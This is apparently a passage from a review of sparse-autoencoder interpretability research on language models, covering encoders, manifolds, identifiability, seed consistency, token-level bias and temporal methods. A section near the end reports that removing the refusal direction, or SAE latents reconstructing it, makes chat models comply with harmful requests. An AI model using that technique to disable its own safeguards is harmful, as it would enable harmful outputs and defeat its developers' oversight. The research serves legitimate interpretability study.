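Hindupur and colleagues tested the four encoders on data with known concepts. In one test, each concept was a cluster of points in a plane. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those close to it. The researchers scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if it fires on every point of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a distant cluster and no more than 0.5 on a near one. Top-k latents did rather poorly on both, and SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

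Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. The top-k SAE used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other encoders used more latents for the larger clusters.

The differences also appeared in the activations of trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had latents that perfectly matched four of ten image classes: tench, English springer spaniels, French horns and petrol pumps.

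These results are good evidence that the encoder affects which concepts an SAE can isolate. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE comes closer to the model's own variables, because the F1 scores measure agreement with categories that people chose. The concepts in these tests are also mutually exclusive, which suits SpaDE's distance-based encoder. A token in ordinary text may involve a language, a topic and a grammatical role at once, and nearby activations would then tend to share the whole combination. SpaDE might therefore favour compounds like "red square" even more than an ordinary SAE does.

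### A circle made of narrow latents

Some concepts form continuous curves or surfaces instead of clusters. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the activations for the days of the week in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lie around a loop. Activations for years, temperatures and colours also lie on curved surfaces of few dimensions, which the researchers call manifolds. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of one value to the centre of the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the position along the curve.

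To see what an SAE does with a loop, suppose that the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once. A larger number n of evenly spaced latents can do the same, if each point activates only its two nearest neighbours. The average L1 norm of the code is then

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The L1 penalty is 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. Reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the penalty favours many narrow latents over a few broad ones.

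Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that each latent fired on its own arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until the circle held dozens of them. They call this tiling. On a loop for the days of the week, tiling would produce one latent for each day. Each latent would be easy to label and would pass a scoring test, but a reader could not tell from the labels that the model places the days on a circle with Sunday next to Monday.

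Like compounds, tiling may use up latents that could represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled an SAE that always assigns its next latent where it reduces the loss most. They assumed the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when n latents are assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

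Whether this happens in real models is unknown, because nobody has measured α or β for them. There is also evidence against it, since the SAEs stopped tiling when the points varied in their distance from the origin as well as their angle. This may be because a latent that fires on a half-space can pick out a narrow arc only if its boundary is far from the origin, and it then misses every point closer in.

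Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama, including L1, JumpReLU and top-k, and measured how many latents each needed to rebuild a manifold. None captured a manifold compactly, which would mean using a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The latents covered overlapping stretches of each curve instead of tiling it neatly, and many more of them took part than the geometry required. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some latents that fired for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. In the region around the loop for days, different latents dominated near different days.

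The SAE's code still contains the geometry, but only in groups of latents. To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues measured which latents tend to fire together or exclude one another, after allowing for how often each fires. This recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions did not work. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which blurs the groups.

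### Many dictionaries for the same activations

Latents can tile a circle in many ways, and rotating them all slightly would fit it just as well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one setting of it could have produced the data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example of concepts that are not identifiable. Suppose that a network is in state u half of the time and in state v the other half. There could be two equally common concepts, c, which always produces u, and d, which always produces v. Or there could be a concept a, present 75% of the time, which produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, and a concept b, present 25% of the time, which always produces v.

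Both explanations predict the same frequencies for u and v, so more data cannot show which is right. But when the network is in state v, the concept is certainly d under one explanation and equally likely to be a or b under the other. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that a concept always produces the same state. The method will return an answer even if that assumption is wrong.

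*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies a classical condition on dictionaries to SAEs. If no 2m directions in a fixed dictionary are linearly dependent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then an activation has at most one exact code with m or fewer active latents. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which the condition rules out. The condition does not by itself make the dictionary unique, and the result requires exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

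Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a stronger result. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a well-behaved set of M, and that features occur in all possible combinations of K. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with a maximum of fewer than K active latents, and a dictionary with fewer than M latents must sometimes use at least 2K. They illustrate this with someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks and saves effort by using one word for the pair. When a tree appears alone, the speaker needs another word to subtract the sidewalk.

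This theorem is the best theoretical argument that a dictionary can be the right one. But its assumption about combinations excludes several of the problematic examples, because no square is both red and blue, and opposite points on a circle never occur together. The theorem also concerns features of the activations, so it does not establish whether the model's later layers use them.

### How far training runs agree

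Researchers can train an SAE twice to test identifiability without knowing the true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

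Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with different random seeds. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, while SAEs with 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Even when they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

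SAEs trained with an L1 penalty learned more consistent latents across runs than top-k SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this on GPT-2 by counting the latents that reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. In an L1 SAE with an L0 of 62, 81% of latents did so, compared with 52% in a top-k SAE with an L0 of 64. However, the L1 SAE explained 83% of the variance, while the top-k SAE explained 89%. Consistency also doesn't prove that the latents are right. Every run has the same penalty, so if the penalty favours "red square" over "red" and "square", all the runs may learn the same wrong latents.

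Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that top-k SAEs can be consistent if researchers choose the design carefully, and report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents. Two SAEs can still differ a good deal with an average this high. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k SAEs on Pythia and found an average similarity of 0.81 between matched directions, but two SAEs shared only about 40% of the latents that either activated on a given token. A multi-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia but slightly lowered both figures, so better reconstruction does not necessarily make two SAEs more similar.

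SAEs find more of the same latents when they are trained on more data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B with SAEs trained on 500 million. The proportion of shared latents rose from 2% to 17% to 29% for a variant of top-k that sets the limit across a batch of tokens, and from 28% to 41% to 47% for ReLU SAEs. Reconstruction quality was close to its final level almost from the start, so it is a poor indicator of whether the latents are still changing.

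The improvement may stop before all the latents agree. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge, but their proof assumes that the features are identifiable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to ten billion tokens, the proportion of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

### Shared subspaces and different levels of detail

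Two SAEs with different latents may still find the same subspace. For example, if a model represents the days of the week on a circle, one SAE might have latents for early in the week and late in the week, while another might have latents for midweek and the weekend. None of the latents would match, but both SAEs would have found the plane that contains the circle.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. The latents that almost never reappeared lay mostly in a region of activation space that changed little between runs. These latents also mattered less than the stable ones, so some of the difference between seeds is in minor details. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable latents. Many responded to word fragments, capital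 letters or punctuation.

This reply is a weaker defence of the labels, because a label describes a single latent, not a subspace. If only the subspace is reproducible, the choice of latents within it, and therefore their labels, depends on the training run. The shared subspace also has an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole activation space, so finding it again provides little information about any particular concept.

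Another reply, from Leask and colleagues, is that dictionaries of different sizes give useful views at different levels of detail. Paulo and Belrose likewise call an SAE a pragmatically useful decomposition. Peng and colleagues go further and argue that larger dictionaries also contain the features found in smaller ones. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and found that about 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. When the SAEs were trained on different texts, between 26% and 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

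These results suggest that dictionary learning finds a stable set of common features. That set may be small, since the roughly 2,900 latents that persisted from the dictionary of 4,096 amount to about 2% of the largest dictionary. It is also unclear whether dictionary learning finds a stable set in activations taken token by token, where the overlap between seeds was often much lower.

### Readable dictionaries that disagree

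Latents that appear in only one run can be as readable as any others. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 on detection, well above the average of 0.72. Its closest partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Another latent in the same SAE, for definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91 and also had no real counterpart. Someone who had trained only the other SAE would have no reason to think these concepts were missing.

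On average, latents found in many runs get higher label scores than those found in only one, so a good label is weak evidence that a latent will reappear. But label scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the language model. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on randomly chosen activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The SAEs trained on the more varied activations had higher label scores in 79% of the comparisons, even though their reconstruction was generally worse. Both SAEs in each comparison used the same language model, so the higher scores came from the choice of training data.

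If a model has one ontology, two dictionaries that divide its activations differently cannot both match it, and we can't tell from good labels on both which is closer. Agreement between runs is a better test, but it cannot rule out an error that all the runs share. For example, every SAE trained on Llama might contain an accurately labeled latent for Tuesday, while the model computes with the day's position on a circle.

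## How working token by token shapes the features

A latent for Tuesday is easy to label because it fires on one word. Other human concepts, such as sarcasm, a wrong answer or a change of plan, don't depend on any particular word, and a language model may represent these too. SAEs are less likely to find them because researchers train SAEs and label their latents one token at a time.

Researchers train an SAE on random batches of activations pooled from many documents. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), for example, used a pool of 128,000 activations and batches of 4,096. Each activation still contains information about earlier tokens, because the model's attention layers copy it forward. But the shuffled batches do not record which activations came from the same passage, and the loss only adds up the errors at single tokens, so it does not reward a latent for staying active through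 a paragraph.

Labelling also happens token by token, because the explainer model relies on marks showing which tokens activate a latent. This is enough when the marked token is "Tuesday", but when a latent is weakly active throughout a formal letter, the marks don't single out anything in particular.

### Why common words get their own latents

Short sequences of tokens dominate the training data, while a whole paragraph hardly ever occurs twice. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm found many words and short phrases over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence of the same length.

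This matters more because a word's activations are partly similar across contexts. In GPT-2 Small, activations changed fairly little when Dooms and Wilhelm removed everything except the last three tokens. They also computed an activation for every token in the vocabulary on its own, and checked which was closest to the activation at the end of a longer text. In every model and layer they tested, including those of a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the closest one belonged to the text's last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20% of the time.

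An SAE can remove a lot of squared error by memorising the typical activation for each common word. The SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm examined represented common tokens with lower error and fewer latents than rare ones.

The sparsity penalty also works against weak, long-lasting signals. With an L1 penalty, a latent of true strength a lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² when it fires. A word latent that fires once at strength 2 and a topic latent that fires on 100 tokens at strength 0.2 both account for a total squared length of 4. At λ = 0.1, the word latent lowers the loss by 3.80 and the topic latent by 2.25. At λ = 0.4, the word latent lowers it by 3.24, but the topic latent no longer lowers it. A top-k rule has a similar effect, because the topic latent would have to be among the k strongest on each of the 100 tokens.

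### How many latents follow single words

Dooms and Wilhelm tested RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. In layer 8, 76% of the latents fired on at least one token presented without context. They estimate that 35% to 45% of latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, so some latents do both. More than half of the first 21 latents in layer 8 responded to particular words or short phrases, such as "told", "recipe" and "Pier". A minority of the layer's latents responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

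GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, and newer counts on larger models use different definitions. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted a latent only if its 20 strongest activations passed three tests. The strongest had to exceed the next by at least 30% of its own value, at least 60% of the 20 had to fall on the same word, and that word had to be complete. Across all layers, 364 of 294,912 latents passed in GPT-2 Small, about 77 of 425,984 in Gemma 2 2B and about 23 of 688,128 in Gemma 2 9B. These counts are compatible with the earlier estimate, because a latent that fired equally strongly on every "told" would fail the 30% test. When the researchers also accepted word fragments, the GPT-2 count rose to 4,227.

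In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted latents that follow ideas. They sampled 1,000 latents from an SAE trained on Qwen3.5-9B and found that only 17.2% responded to a stable concept or function that could not be reduced to a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern. The other latents may not all be word detectors, since a latent without any clear pattern would also fail this test.

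Word latents often respond to a word's form instead of its meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18% to 32% of the active latents in each layer of GPT-2 did not distinguish between senses of the same word. A dictionary four times larger gave almost the same result, so having too few latents does not seem to be the cause.

Even latents that appear to track something abstract may depend on a few words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, using models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents that best separated written-out reasoning from general text. They then inserted a few of each latent's most strongly activating tokens into general text. This significantly raised the activity of between 45% and 90% of the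 latents. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to examine 248 of the remaining latents. For every one, Gemini produced both text without reasoning that activated the latent and reworded reasoning that did not.

Ma and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which a reasoning activation is the sum of a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a part that varies with the wording and the steps and is spread at random over many directions. Suppose each part has a length of about 1, the varying part covers 100 directions, and λ = 0.5. The penalty shrinks the cue from 1 to 0.75. The components of the varying part are typically about 0.1, and the penalty removes any below 0.25, so only about one in 80 remains.

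The model assumes that examples of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. If they shared one, an SAE could learn a latent for it. Ma and colleagues also ranked the latents by their highest value at any token in a passage, which favours latents that spike on a single word. Their result is therefore good evidence against the usual way of finding "reasoning latents", but weaker evidence that SAEs contain none.

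A language model has to represent the current word somehow, so word latents are not simply inventions of the method. In 208 combinations of layer and SAE, Cho and colleagues removed latents whose directions resembled a word's embedding, the vector with which the model first represents that word. In 178 of these combinations, the removal lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than removing a comparable latent did. The size of the effect depended on the SAE. With one family, trained on Llama models, the word kept roughly its original rank after the removal in 96% to 98% of cases when the researchers read the ranking directly from the same layer.

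### Taking the current word out of the activation

To free latents for other uses, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a separate way to reconstruct the current token. They added a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so that the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + w(t)

where w(t) is the table's vector for the current token t. Each vector starts from the activation that the model computes for the token without context, and training then adjusts it. The encoder does not change, but the latents now only have to supply what the table leaves out.

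In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, SAEs with the table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Fewer than 5% of their latents responded to any single token on its own. In a small test on Pythia 1.4B, replacing activations with an ordinary top-k SAE's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5% in three layers. Adding the table reduced these increases to 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%.

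The researchers then rated 20 latents from each SAE for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Complexity ranges from 1, for a latent that responds to single tokens, to 5, for one with a deep meaning. Consistency ranges from 1, for no visible pattern, to 5, for no exceptions.

| SAE | Complexity, ordinary | Complexity, with table | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, with table |
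|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Twenty latents per SAE is a small sample, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary. But the difference in complexity is large, and it came from changing the SAE while the language model stayed the same. So the method is at least partly responsible for the large share of word latents in an ordinary dictionary, even if the model does represent each of those words.

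The table removes only single tokens, so common phrases remain. Among the first 25 latents of the top-k SAE with the table, only one responded to the theme of a whole text, in this case the plot of a film. Many of the others responded to parts of words, pairs of words or short phrases.

### The assumption that tokens are independent

A lookup table leaves the other tokens in a passage out of account. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, set out what SAEs assume about them. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so, as with the Laplace prior, it corresponds to a product of probabilities. If zₜ is the sparse code for token t, the prior for a text of T tokens is

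P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

with the same distribution P for every token. This means that the code for one token provides no information about the code for the next. The number of active latents also follows the same distribution everywhere, so the SAE expects the 500th token to need no more latents than the second.

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with the activations of two language models. They estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position in a text. The number grew steadily with position, whereas it stayed nearly constant for an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. When they approximated each activation as a weighted sum of earlier ones, the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance.

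Some of that 80% would arise by chance. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, 500 random directions would explain about 22% of a random vector. The preceding 500 tokens will also contain many of the same common words, which helps reconcile the result with the finding that activations resemble those of their last token alone. Even so, 80% is far more than independent activations would give.

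The codes can be dependent even under an independence prior. If neighbouring activations are similar, an SAE may well give them similar codes, because it applies the same encoder to both. The proof shows only that the penalty never favours a consistent code over an erratic one. Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE sometimes cannot keep its codes consistent. If activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE must switch to different latents between some neighbouring points. This is more likely late in a text, where the activations occupy more dimensions.

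### Predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues designed an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ D pₜ + D nₜ

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions. The predictable code pₜ is a weighted combination of codes from earlier tokens, and an attention layer computes the weights. A top-k encoder computes the novel code nₜ from the remainder, xₜ − D pₜ. Only the novel code has to be sparse. The attention layer can use the current activation, so the predictable code is not strictly a forecast.

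The researchers trained this system and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as the best SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 66%. Much of the predictable part must therefore change little from one token to the next.

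The researchers separated the slow changes in the activations from the fast ones to see which part an ordinary SAE resembles. They then scored how closely each code matches each part, where a score of 1 means that the code and the part have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

| Code | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
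| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Top-k SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens came from the same event. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity even within an event, and clustering them mostly grouped identical words.

In 1,000 conversations between a user and an assistant, the predictable codes separated the two speakers and changed smoothly over each conversation, while the SAE codes changed erratically. The researchers trained both methods on the base version of Gemma and tested them on the version tuned for chat, so this structure carried over to a somewhat different model.

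Lubana and colleagues also tested garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but most readers first take "the old man" as a phrase. The researchers compared 50 such sentences with clear versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable codes for subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both versions, while those between SAE codes changed a lot. The researchers conclude that the predictable part reflects the correct parse. This is the least convincing of their results, because a code that hardly changed over a short sentence would also give similar values for both versions.

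Most of this evidence describes the activations but doesn't show how the model uses them. In one test of this, the researchers arranged nine words in a network and gave Gemma a long random walk through it, from which it learned which words were neighbours. They then replaced the predictable code at the last token with the code for a different word. For four of the nine words, Gemma's next predictions shifted to that word's neighbours. The same edit with SAE codes didn't produce this shift for any of the words.

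The method also showed limits in a late layer of Llama, where the novel part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context they no longer need for choosing the next token, in which case ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

### Are slow variables less human?

Lubana and colleagues produced automatic labels, such as "Optimism", "University" and "Slang", only for the novel part. The predictable part reflects events, speakers and sentence structure, which are also familiar human concepts. These may be harder to label because there is no single token to mark, and dictionaries designed to contain slow latents make it possible to test this.

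In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept one vector per token but reserved a fifth of the latents for variables that change slowly across a text. They added a loss term that encourages similar values for these latents on adjacent tokens and different values in unrelated texts. When they joined text from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the slow latents switched at the joins, and one active in the last passage was labelled "Worship and spiritual practices". The automated interpretability score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.83, the same as for an ordinary SAE, but this score covers the whole dictionary, so the slow latents could still be harder to label than the rest.

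Training on a larger unit of text tests the effect of working token by token more directly. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. Averaging cancels much of what varies from word to word and keeps what persists. To label the latents, they showed Claude whole turns instead of marked tokens. In one turn from a public collection of chatbot conversations, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. One of the averaged latents active on this turn was labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The token-level SAE had latents for digits and arithmetic, but none of its latents active on the turn was about the mistake.

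Der and colleagues chose that example by hand, but they also compared the labels on 2,000 turns. A judge model shown two lists of labels for a turn picked the one from the averaged latents as the more complete description in 88% of comparisons. This test favours human categories, since the judge worked from a summary with fields such as content and voice. When the judge had to find the right turn among ten using only the labels, it succeeded 95% of the time with token-level latents and 74% with averaged ones.

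Wang and colleagues tried a similar method on ordinary text, averaging over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The share of latents that passed their test for concepts rose from 17.2% to 34.8%. They then took passages in which the writer abandons one plan for another and removed cues such as "wait". The best chunk-level latent still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while token-level latents, including those from a version of the SAE by Bhalla and colleagues, detected under 5%. That SAE had performed best on the original passages, which suggests that it relied on the cue words.

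Many slow variables therefore seem to be as human as word latents, just harder to find by marking tokens. But every unit of text produced readable labels of a matching kind (words for tokens, topics for passages), so we can't tell from readability which unit the model uses. Wang and colleagues found that adding chunk-level directions to the activations steered the model's writing towards the labelled concept better than adding token-level directions did. This is evidence that the model responds to these directions, but not that it computes with averages. Der and colleagues point to earlier findings that models gather information at particular tokens, for example by summarising a sentence at its full stop. An average gives the full stop the same weight as every other token, so a latent trained on averages may have an accurate label and still blur a variable that the model stores at a single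 token.

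## What human text contributes, in the model and in the dictionary

Human-written text enters the procedure twice. Developers train a language model on one corpus, and researchers later run another corpus through the trained model to collect activations for the SAE. Concepts that the model learned from its own corpus are inherited, while those that come only from the SAE's corpus are manufactured. Researchers can separate the two by changing the SAE's corpus while keeping the model fixed, or by studying models that never saw text.

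### The dictionary's corpus

Chat models refuse harmful requests, and a single direction in their activations largely controls this. Researchers find this refusal direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The direction is a good test for an SAE because the model clearly uses it and researchers found it without an SAE.

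One group of researchers ran this test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on its activations, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One SAE used text from the Pile, a collection of mostly web text, and the other used conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers tried to rebuild the refusal direction as a weighted sum of a few latents' directions. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

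The two SAEs' latents also had different meanings. The most relevant latent in the chat SAE fires at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most relevant latent in the web-text SAE often fires at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second most relevant on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest in direction to refusal seems to respond to any mention of harm, including single words such as "bomb". Removing the direction of the best chat latent made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often than removing the refusal direction did. Removing the direction of the best web-text latent was less effective.

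The likely reason is that web pages mention harm often but rarely contain harmful instructions to a chatbot, so an SAE trained on them gains little from a latent for such instructions. The researchers also trained SAEs on the base model, which had not had chat training. A base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on web text. In this case, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

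Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, give a more favourable account of SAEs trained on web text. They trained top-k SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using two billion tokens of web text, and then applied the SAEs to chat. Switching the text from web pages to conversations increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching the model from base to chat added another 2% to 3%. They conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones.

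The two results are compatible, because an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still represent one important direction badly. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the most relevant latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and a weighted sum of 64 latents reached 0.51. Removing this reconstructed direction still made the model comply with about 90% of harmful requests, as removing the true direction did. The web-text SAE had therefore captured much of what the model uses to refuse, but spread it over dozens of latents, so someone reading their labels one by one could easily miss it. Both studies found that changing the text did more damage than changing the model.

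The text researchers use to search a finished dictionary also matters. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable. They selected latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with questions about them. The best single latents were right about 80% of the time on other SQuAD examples, compared with about 90% for a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations.

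Heindrich and colleagues then tried the same latents on other kinds of question. Several worked well on equations that might be missing a variable, and a few worked on questions about celebrities' ages, where the model has to recognise the name. The latents did badly on yes/no questions about a passage. Using several latents together improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. An earlier layer did contain good latents for all three kinds of question, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them.

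A researcher who had looked only at SQuAD might have labelled one of these latents "unanswerable question", and the label would have passed a test on similar text. The SAE may not be at fault, since the linear probe also transferred unevenly and did badly on celebrities. Perhaps Gemma has no single variable for answerability, and checks separately for an unfamiliar name, a missing number or an irrelevant passage. People would call the question "unanswerable" in all three cases, but that is weak evidence that the model has one feature for them.

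### Regularities that the model never uses

An SAE can miss some of a model's features if it is trained on the wrong text. Whatever the text, it can also learn latents for variables that the model doesn't have. The critics who made the coloured-shapes argument against SAEs illustrate this with a model that computes a function of two inputs, x and y. In all the data, x and y happen to lie on a complicated curve. The model treats them as unrelated, but its activations still trace the curve because they are computed from the inputs.

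Suppose a small network receives the width w and height h of a rectangle and returns the perimeter, 2w + 2h. Every rectangle in the data has an area of 16, so the inputs all lie on the curve h = 16/w. The network has not learned this constraint, since it correctly returns 40 for a 10 by 10 rectangle, which is off the curve. If its activations are the pair (w, h), an SAE with enough latents will divide the curve into short stretches, and we could label the latents "tall and narrow", "roughly square" and "low and wide". These labels would accurately predict where each latent is active. But the network has no variable for shape, since it only adds w and h and doubles the sum.

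Many traits of human writing tend to occur together. Recipes, for example, tend to have short sentences, imperative verbs and metric or American units. A language model may use some of these connections and ignore others, and an SAE cannot distinguish the two from the activations. The SAE may therefore recover categories people use to organise texts, even where the model has only separate variables for the individual traits.

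Activations can also be a poor guide to which variables matter. In the online discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one researcher cites work in which activations mostly reflected features that were simple, common or learned early in training, even though the network also computed harder ones. An SAE minimises squared error, so it will use its latents for the features that make up most of the activation. In text, the simple and common features are often ones people already have names for.

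### Intervening on a latent

Researchers can check whether the model uses a latent by changing it and watching the output, as Bricken and colleagues did with their latent for Arabic script. This test is much better than a label score because the result depends on the model's later layers.

However, an effect on the output does not by itself show that the network uses the labelled feature. Suppose the "roughly square" latent in the rectangle network has the direction (0.71, 0.71), pointing equally towards width and height. Adding one unit of it raises the perimeter by 2 × (0.71 + 0.71), or about 2.8. The network has no variable for squareness, but the output changes because the direction overlaps with the sum of width and height, which the network does use. The researcher therefore has to compare the effect with the one expected from the label. Among rectangles with an area of 16, the square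 has the smallest perimeter, so making the rectangle "more square" should have lowered the output.

Such predictions are harder to make for a language model. One participant in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* suggested that steering, or removing a direction, is more or less sufficient to establish that the model uses it. Someone replied that nobody knows how the model should ideally behave after the intervention. A latent that is only close to a feature would also pass this test. If its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, adding it moves the activation 80% as far along the true direction as adding the true one would, and the output might look much the same.

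A failed test can also mislead, because the best direction for detecting a variable may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose an activation is the sum of two overlapping features, one along (1, 0) and the other along (0.6, 0.8). To measure the first without interference from the second, we need a vector at right angles to the second, such as (1, −0.75). But adding this vector to the activation raises the first feature by about 1.56 and lowers the second by about 0.94. Someone who steered with the detector would see side effects and might wrongly conclude that the model had no such feature. An SAE has separate vectors for reading and writing, which reduces this problem if it has learned both correctly.

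A more demanding version of the test uses small changes. A network in superposition has to tolerate interference, so it should suppress small disturbances in arbitrary directions and respond sooner to disturbances along its own features. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions*, an online research note, tests this idea on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. The researchers built directions for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female by taking the difference between the average activations on two sets of 30 matched prompts for each pair. They then rotated an early activation towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how much an activation near the end of the model changed.

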